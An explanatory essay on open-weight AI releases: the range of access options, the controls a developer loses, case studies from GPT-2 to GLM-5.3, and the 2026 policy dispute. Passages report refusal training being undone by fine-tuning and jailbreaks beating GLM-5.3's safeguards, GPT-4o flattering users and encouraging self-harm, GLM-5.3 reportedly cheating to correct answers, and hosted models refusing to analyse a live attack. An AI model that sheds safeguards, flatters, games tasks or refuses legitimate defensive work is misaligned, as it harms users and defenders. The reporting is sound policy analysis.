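# Deciding which AI models may be released with open weights, and who decides

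## What is an open-weight release, and why does it call for a decision?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published models this way. Other models are closed. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers use the models by sending requests to them. According to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) in 2025 were open-weight. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

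Each model calls for a new decision about whether to release its weights, because models differ enormously in what they can do and a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them. Public argument about these models, though, tends to be for or against openness in general.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a program that turns a text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random, and training on trillions of words gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions. Whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or network protocols is stored in the weights. The program that does the arithmetic is short, and free versions exist for most designs, so anyone with the file of weights has, for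 practical purposes, the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). A file of that size fits on an ordinary external drive.

A person with the file can run the model in private, copy it, study its inner workings, or build it into other software. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but it works just as well for training a model to stop refusing requests.

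Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train one kind, refusals, into the weights. They also run separate programs that filter requests and answers, and they watch customers' accounts for signs of abuse.

Most published models are not open source, though many people call them that. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) kept the term for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Few developers release this much. Among the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none comes with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference matters a lot for science, since nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone, but less for a decision about release, because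 the weights are enough to use and alter the model.

### The range of release options

Between a secret model and a fully open one lie several stopping points. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set them out as a gradient, and later writers have refined it. In simplified form:

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
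| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Accounts, filters, monitoring and the model itself | Midjourney's image generator |
| API access (a connection for other software) | Build the model into their own products | The same | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt a copy that stays with the developer | The same, and the fine-tuning process | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
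| Gated download | Hold the weights, once approved | Who gets the first copies | Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023 |
| Publication of weights | Download, run and change the model without asking | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Kimi K3 |
| Open source | Also inspect and repeat the training | Very little | Ai2's OLMo |

Gated download is the least stable of these. An approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague without the developer knowing. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that someone leaked them twelve days after the hosted release. Gates still put an obstacle in the way, so Solaiman does not conclude that they are useless, but they are a poor safeguard when a single leaked copy would do the damage.

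A developer can also widen access to a single model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the framework, did this with GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then offered API access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer therefore often has to decide which form of access to offer, and when.

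### What the developer loses

A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, block a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists roughly these controls and adds that the developer loses each one over every copy that someone downloads, but they are not all lost in the same way.

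The first safeguards lost in an open-weight release are those outside the model, such as filters. A developer may publish its filters along with the weights, but the user decides whether to switch them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes disabling them as trivial.

Releasing a model's weights also ends the developer's monitoring of how those copies are used. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, where staff may notice that an account keeps asking for malware and close the account. A downloaded model can run on the user's own hardware without sending usage data to anyone, so the developer may learn of misuse much later or never.

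A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. An attacker doesn't have to collect the examples, because the model can be made to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Not every attacker needs the skill to remove the safeguards, since one competent team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

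The most robust protection seems to be removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to uncover. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information when using it.

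Faults are also harder to correct after an open-weight release. The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for all users overnight, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install the corrected version. An attacker who benefits from the fault will keep using the old one.

Finally, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer fully withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that it could not have done the same if a similar problem had come to light in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where most people find open models, can delete a model's files, and Bengio and colleagues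 think this is a real barrier to casual misusers, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Developers don't have full control over closed models either. These models also give harmful answers, and customers have overridden the safeguards of hosted ones by fine-tuning them through an API. Releasing the weights also passes control from the developer to the user, which can benefit legitimate users, since a company that can cut off a criminal's access to a model can also cut off a hospital's. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of running a model oneself: sensitive data stays in-house, the model does not change without notice, and no supplier can cut off access.

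### The asymmetry

A developer can release a model's weights at any time, but no one can recall them afterward, so withholding them keeps both options available. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies that firmly support open weights, accepts that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

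Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that its model would enable serious harm, and three more months of testing would settle the matter. Waiting means losing three months of benefits, while publishing now runs a 5% risk of a harm that no later discovery can undo. If the possible harm is large, waiting looks sensible even though the model is probably fine. But this argument depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody tests the model during the delay, the developer ends up where it began. Holding the model back also protects little if an equally capable one is already free to download. And some of the losses from delay are permanent, since a researcher who needed the model in those months does not get them back. The fact that publication can't be undone is a good reason to ask for better evidence before releasing weights than before a hosted launch, but it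 does not show that the weights should be withheld.

### Downloadable is not the same as usable

Someone who has the file may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues worked out what hardware two large open models of early 2025 required. Even compressed, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. DeepSeek v3 needed eight chips of a more expensive type, which came to $256,000 before the cost of servers. Kimi K3, whose file is nearly four times the size of the compressed Llama, needs even more hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most commonly named obstacle to using open models was infrastructure cost, at 27%.

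Most people get around this by paying someone else to run the model. Six inference platforms outside China supported Kimi K3 from the first day (张, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). These platforms can choose to monitor their customers, which would restore some oversight, though it would be divided among many companies. A user who wants to avoid monitoring can rent chips and run the model themselves.

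Hardware requirements limit misuse, but they stop students and small clinics before they stop a state agency or a rich criminal group. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The requirements also fall over time, as engineers compress large models and train small ones to imitate them.

### Blanket rules and case-by-case decisions

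A blanket rule bans, permits or exempts open-weight models as a class, regardless of what each model can do. In a case-by-case decision, someone examines the model, and the answer depends on what they find. A rule that exempts all models below some level of ability from testing is not a blanket rule by this definition, because it still depends on what a model can do.

Two hypothetical models show where blanket rules go wrong. Lark is small enough to run on a laptop and summarises medical notes in Swahili. It is worse at programming than dozens of models that are already free to download. Harrier finds unknown flaws in widely used server software and writes working attacks on them, and does both better than any other model or tool its users can get. It can work this way for hours without supervision.

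A ban would stop the release of both Lark and Harrier. Banning Lark would hurt the clinic that wanted to keep patients' notes on its own computer, without hindering criminals, who already have better tools. Under an exemption, both models could be released. An extortion gang could then download Harrier, train away its refusals and run it on rented chips, and the developer would have no way to notice or intervene. Defenders would get Harrier too, and the signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They may be right about Harrier if hospitals and power companies could repair the flaws faster than the gang could exploit them, but an exemption wouldn't require anyone to check this before the weights are public.

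Blanket rules are cheap to apply, firms can plan around them, and they leave little room for lobbying. Examining models takes money and time, and it gives the examiner discretion that somebody may abuse. If open models were much alike, or if tests revealed nothing, a blanket rule might well be the better choice. But with models as different as Lark and Harrier, a blanket rule would lead to errors too large to accept, and a quick first check would be enough to clear Lark for release.

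The political debate is already partly about this question. Kimi K3 prompted talk in Washington of restrictions, which in turn prompted the industry letter, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* and called for mandatory safety tests of all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, a series of posts on the site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. The suspicion behind this reply is reasonable. If a test requires safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and no known safeguard does, then a case-by-case procedure will refuse every highly capable model, which amounts to a ban on releasing them with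 open weights.

Whether that happens depends on three things that people often conflate. The first is the evidence, including which tests count, whether they cover only the model as shipped or also a version that a skilled attacker has retrained, and which existing tools to compare it with. The second is the threshold, or how much added risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agrees that Harrier cuts the time needed to break into a hospital network from a month to two days, they can't settle by measurement whether that is too much to accept in return for what defenders gain. The third is authority, or who decides. The developer knows Harrier best and profits from its release, while the hospitals that would suffer the attacks have no part in the choice unless a law or procedure gives them one.

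## How have developers decided about particular models?

So far, the decision to release a model has mostly been the developer's. In each of the five cases below, the company that trained the model chose whether and when to publish it. The companies differed in how long they waited and in what they let the public see first.

| Model | Developer | Evidence public by the time of full release | Route | Days from announcement to full weights |
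|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Reports on misuse, detection and how credible readers found the text | Four sizes, smallest first; research partners had the larger ones early | 264 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Meta | Technical paper, with trials of help for hackers and weapon-makers | Download after accepting Meta's licence | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | DeepSeek | Technical paper on training and reasoning, without tests for dangerous abilities | Free download, app and API | 0 |
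| Kimi K3, 2026 | Moonshot AI | Leaderboard results; US and British government tests the same month | Hosted access, then download | 11 |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Z.AI | Detailed capability scores, including for hacking; no results from the safety evaluation | Security partners and paying subscribers, then download | 11 |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. It published only a much smaller version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this rollout the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

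In the meantime, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside research groups and published their findings. In a study at Cornell, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

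The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the staged release may have limited it or GPT-2 may never have been much use to a propagandist. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full-size model, two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of it, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. So for the last two and a half months of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

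The comparison between sizes was probably the most useful result of the delay. The second-largest version was already public and the largest was barely more convincing, so OpenAI had a reasonable estimate of how little releasing the largest would add. A developer with one large model and no smaller versions of it can't make that comparison.

### Three releases without a stated safety delay

Meta announced and published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024. It had tested the model beforehand. In one trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking tasks, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. The model gave them no significant advantage. A trial on planning chemical and biological attacks had the same result. The trials provided evidence about added risk, which is more than most developers had offered until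 then, but Meta designed them, ran them and judged the results.

Meta also had business reasons to publish. In an open letter the same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, a threshold that only its largest rivals would reach.

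On 20 January 2025, two months after a hosted preview, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with a technical paper. The paper explained the training in unusual detail but did not report whether R1 could help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. A revised version, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the weights, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek had also replaced its custom licence with the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people do almost anything with the files. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that many model makers, most of them Chinese, then adopted MIT or similarly permissive terms in 2025.

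Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The Wire China reports that K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of the launch. Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run K3. Commey treats it as a case in which access begins when a user has both the weights and the hardware.

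The most informative public evidence about K3's risks came from governments. In July, American and British evaluators tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any task. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it in 20 tasks on average. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the American evaluators, still ranked K3 above every earlier open-weight model for hacking, with a score of 32%. These results support Moonshot's choice fairly well, though Moonshot may not have relied on them.

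### GLM-5.3

Four weeks after K3's launch, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which was clearly better at hacking than K3. Z.AI had built it from the same base as its previous model, GLM-5.2, but trained it for much longer on programming and security tasks. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32.2% in the same table, almost exactly NIST's figure. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards that Anthropic supplies only to vetted organisations.

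In a statement on 14 August, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI acknowledged the danger and announced a staged release. Security partners would get access first, and the weights would follow once "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations" were complete, which the company expected to take about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before. Wagner's praise should be treated with some caution because Concordia and Z.AI wrote a risk framework for open-weight models together.

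The release was less strictly staged than the statement suggests. Interconnects, the newsletter of the researcher Nathan Lambert, noted on launch day that subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan could already use GLM-5.3, so the general public did not have to wait for the partners to finish testing. The partners may have had a fuller version, because Z.AI reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

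Z.AI also said how long the delay would last when it announced it. It made the release conditional on completing the evaluations but named no result that would lead it to withhold the weights, though a bad finding might still have led it to postpone. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT firm noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule.

Z.AI documented the model's abilities thoroughly. The card gives the number of tasks, the software around the model, the time limits and the steps taken against cheating, and noze points out that these details let a third party repeat or contest the scores. The card gives no details of the safety evaluation, including who the partners were, what they tried, what they found or what Z.AI changed as a result. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) does name two universities and six Chinese security companies that had worked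 with Z.AI on trials before the launch. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, which is strong evidence of the model's abilities but not that it was safe to publish.

### What the eleven days achieved

Z.AI told Reuters that it would use the time to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Later tests suggest that the safeguards were weak. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the published version of GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests.

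Anthropic's researchers reached a similar verdict in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Neither test is perfect evidence. Anthropic sells a rival product, so it has an interest in showing that open weights are hard to protect. A model might also accept a task in Irregular's simulated network and still refuse someone who openly asks for help robbing a bank. But the two results agree, and they are unsurprising given how Z.AI protects the model. Baptista and Chen list three layers of protection that Z.AI described: screening requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is part of the downloaded file. The "trusted access" programme for sensitive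 functions has the same weakness, because anyone with the weights can try those functions without being verified. Z.AI acknowledged in a post on X that it could not control how people changed or used the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A delay can also help by giving defenders a head start, even if the safeguards are useless afterwards. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts how some defenders used GLM-5.3 during the window. The chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel said his engineers had tried using it to find bugs in websites, and Z.AI opened a service that scans code for flaws. Judging whether this made anyone safer would require knowing how many serious flaws partners found and repaired before 25 August. The later tests can't show this because they measured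 the model. Eleven days is also a short time for such work. Anthropic had restricted its first model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders since the spring, and Fasano and colleagues credit that programme with finding more than 10,000 flaws before comparable models reached the public.

The same tests confirm that Z.AI's stated reason for the delay was sound, although the delay seems to have done little to address the concern. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of Anthropic's trials, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. The gap looked wider in Irregular's tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten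 scenarios, though these were not the same scenarios GLM-5.3 was given.

### Safety or sales?

One way to test whether safety was the real reason for the delay is to compare it with releases for which the developer gave no such reason. Moonshot also waited eleven days with Kimi K3, and if Wagner is right that Z.AI was the first Chinese developer to cite safety publicly, Moonshot had not done so. Z.AI itself had waited only three days two months earlier, with GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that subscribers got the model on 13 June 2026, and NIST (2026) dates the release of the weights to 16 June. Safety therefore has to explain about eight extra days if the comparison is with GLM-5.2, but none if it is with Kimi K3.

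Offering hosted access before releasing the weights makes commercial sense anyway. Until the release, Z.AI is the only seller, charging $18 to $168 a month for a subscription. Afterwards, other companies can offer the same model for less. Lambert adds that benchmark scores directly affect Z.AI's share price. Calling a model too powerful to release immediately also advertises it, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. Z.AI's launch relied on the comparison with Mythos, and Baptista and Chen observe that the language of its partner scheme echoed that of Anthropic's.

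However, Z.AI may have cared about more than sales. It could have repeated the three-day gap and said nothing about risk. Instead, it published its hacking scores and warned of misuse, which drew attention to open weights just as, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate them.

The licence's purpose is ambiguous too. It follows the MIT text almost word for word, but adds that a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, must pass a security review before selling access to the model. Z.AI determines the review's scope and method. A review makes sense because very large hosts could put the model in front of many users, including malicious ones, but these hosts are also the companies best placed to undercut Z.AI's own service. Smaller hosts need no review, and neither does anyone who uses GLM-5.3 Flash, which is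 less than half the size of the full model and has the plain MIT licence. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model by 2 September. Exempting Flash is reasonable if it is much weaker at hacking, but Z.AI would have to show that. For now, the clause looks like a primarily commercial term that also has a safety benefit.

Developers often have mixed motives, whether they release weights or withhold them. OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models in July 2025, citing a need for more safety tests, and released them in early August. Also in July, Zuckerberg wrote that safety concerns about superintelligence would require Meta to be careful about what it published, a year after he had made the business case for publishing. Meta was by then spending enormous sums to catch up with the leading developers, and a company in that position has more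 to lose by giving its best model away. Outsiders can't separate safety reasons from commercial ones by reading a developer's statements. They could if the developer had said in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the weights, and then kept to that when it was expensive.

### The developers' standing rules

Some developers have written down rules for these decisions. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which preceded its current Advanced AI Scaling Framework, sorted models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the takeover of a well-protected corporate network. If a model would help significantly, Meta rated it high-risk and would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If a model would make the catastrophe possible in a way nothing else did, Meta would stop developing it. Researchers inside and outside the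 company contributed to the rating, and senior managers made the final decision.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. As an additional layer, a committee of the board can delay a launch until the company has addressed safety concerns. The committee is somewhat independent of the people who want the launch, but its members are still responsible for the company's success.

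Sixteen companies, including Meta, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Z.AI, made a broader promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the sixteen. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry association, which cover risk-management teams and adversarial testing.

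These promises contain little that is specific to open weights. A developer who applies a hosted model's threshold to downloadable weights is relying on filters and account checks that are no longer there. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, write that thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist when they drew up their framework. They propose that evaluation results trigger restrictions sooner for open weights than for hosted models. The passages of Z.AI's 14 August statement that Lambert and Reuters quote do not tie the release of GLM-5.3 to any such trigger.

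Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can check the developer's decision better than they could for any closed model. Irregular could download the exact version that Z.AI had released and test it for as long as it liked, without Z.AI's permission. Before publication, outsiders see only what the developer shows them. The American evaluators finished their assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after its weights came out, and published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, again about three weeks after release. Such evidence can inform the next release decision, but it comes too late to change the decision about the model tested. If a developer decides against publishing, outsiders have no weights to test and must rely on the developer's account of the danger.

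## Which interests of society limit a developer's choice?

Meta and Z.AI decided what to do with their models because they had built them. A developer can defend this arrangement on several grounds. It paid for the training, and owners can normally sell, share or keep what they have made. Weights are also information, which people in free societies can usually publish without permission, though constitutions differ in how much they protect this. And the developer knows the model better than anyone else.

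These are good reasons to start with the developer, but they don't settle the matter. Property rights have limits; for example, a warehouse owner may not store explosives next to a school. Weights differ from an essay because anyone who downloads them can use them to perform tasks. The developer's knowledge is also limited. OpenAI knew how GPT-2 had been built but relied on outside researchers to learn how propagandists could use it. A developer knows even less about the hospital networks that its model might help someone attack.

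The main limit on the developer's claim is the effect of its choice on people outside the transaction. If a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, the attack affects patients who, unlike the developer and the person who downloaded the model, never agreed to the exchange. Withholding a model also affects outsiders, such as a water company whose security staff can't get a tool as good as the attackers'.

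Most people think exposing someone to danger is worse than failing to give them something useful, and a company has no general duty to give its products away. So outsiders usually have a stronger claim against a dangerous release than against a refusal to release. Their claim against a refusal is stronger when attackers already have the capability and defenders do not. It is also stronger when a company asks the state to stop other developers from publishing, because the company is then interfering in exchanges between other people as well as withholding its own property.

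### What outsiders have at stake

Safety from attack is the strongest reason to hold a model back. It applies only to models that would make it much easier than it already is to do things like hack a hospital or grow a dangerous virus. That includes Harrier, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, but not Lark, which summarises medical notes. Developers may need to be more cautious about biology than hacking. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, fears that a capable model could help people weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials. Defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up covid-19 vaccine development. If Amodei is right, giving defenders the same biology model would do little to offset the danger.

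Defenders need tools that are comparable to the attackers' and that work in an emergency. This interest is strongest for models that are good at hacking, which are also the ones there is a safety reason to withhold. When hosted models refused to analyse a live attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff used their own copy of GLM-5.2. But publication is only one way to meet the need. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own premises, or that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with full logging. Both options help only organisations that have been included in advance.

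Society has an interest in competition, which requires that customers have alternatives. Any model good enough to replace a paid one in ordinary work serves this interest, even if it is well behind the frontier. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. The firm is an interested party because it invests in AI companies and signed the Nvidia letter. Competition also matters politically, because a company that controls the best models has power over everyone who depends on them. Open weights reduce that power only partly because, as Amodei points out, people still need large amounts of computing to train and run open models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei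 wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Researchers need weights for experiments that a hosted service does not allow, such as altering a model's inner workings and watching what changes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Small models are enough for many of these experiments, but outsiders who want to know whether a particular frontier model is dangerous have to examine that model. Gated access can allow this scrutiny if the developer cannot choose only friendly examiners.

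Privacy and local control matter to anyone whose data should stay on site. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate uses of open models. A modest model that runs on affordable hardware is often enough for these uses, except for some security testing.

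Countries without frontier laboratories have an interest in models that nobody abroad can switch off. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline and, The Next Web reported, cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Kahn relays a report that the British government then began to assess how losing access to such models would affect the country. These countries need strong general models. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, from hacking tests, that leading open-weight systems perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so a country that relied on them would not be far behind. It would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips and for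 the next version.

These interests conflict less often than one would think from the public debate, because most of the benefits of open weights for privacy, research and prices come from models too weak to cause much concern. The hard cases are the few most capable models, whose release would most benefit defenders and dependent countries but also pose the greatest risk to potential victims.

### Why a developer's incentives miss these interests

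Commey expresses a developer's aim as *U* = *π* − *χJ*, where *π* is the developer's profit from a given way of releasing the model, *J* is the expected harm to everyone, with later harm counted for less, and *χ* is the share of that harm the developer bears. Society has an interest in all of the harm, and also in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. A developer that maximizes *U* can therefore publish too little or too much.

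Suppose that hosting a model would earn its developer $300 million more than publishing it, and that publication would bring everyone else $800 million in net benefits. Publication would leave society $500 million better off, but the developer will keep the weights private. Now suppose that publishing another model would earn its developer $100 million more than hosting it, by winning market share, and would bring users $400 million in benefits but cause $1 billion in expected harm. If the developer bears 2% of that harm, or $20 million, it still gains $80 million by publishing, so it will publish even though society loses $500 million.

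Subscription income is the most obvious reason to publish too little. Commey adds that a hosted model makes users dependent and gives the developer data about how they use it. The developer keeps these advantages whether or not withholding the model makes anyone safer. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) models this trade-off for a developer that bargains with the firms adapting its product. If the developer opens the model, it loses its share of their revenue and gains only reputation. Investors add to the pressure to withhold because, as Fast Company Middle East observes, those who funded closed laboratories will not earn the returns they want if the product is free.

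A company publishes too much when openness helps its business and the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Free weights can make a rival's product hard to sell, encourage other companies to build add-ons, or establish a technical standard. Meta published Llama 3.1 partly for such reasons.

The value of an open release to society can differ greatly from its value to the developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that developers who build on AI models gained the equivalent of 18% to 49% of a year's paid revenue, depending on the estimation method, as the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The sellers' models lost value faster as the gap narrowed. Not every lost subscription is a gain for society, because subscriptions pay for training. If nobody could recover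 the cost of a frontier model, there would eventually be fewer good models to open.

### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had tried several times to restrict Chinese open models before Kimi K3 appeared, according to an Axios report of 20 July summarised in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation stopped each attempt, but after K3 a restriction looked more likely.

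The industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed on 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included chipmakers, cloud operators, security companies and venture funds. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but Anthropic was not among them.

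The Nvidia letter argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also claims that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. It reasons that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't see, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that many people can find and repair the faults of an open model. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and calls for protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

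Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted the letter's points about access and customer control and, for at least some uses, its point about competition. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers; he thought the opposite at least as likely.

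Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, and it hardly matters for that purpose whether the weights are public. His second was misuse by attackers, but a ban would bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers), and mandatory safety tests, which he thought would work only if China took part.

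Many critics did not believe him. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" as early as October 2025. The term usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator, but Sacks used it to mean frightening the government into rules that Anthropic could meet and its competitors could not. In July he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

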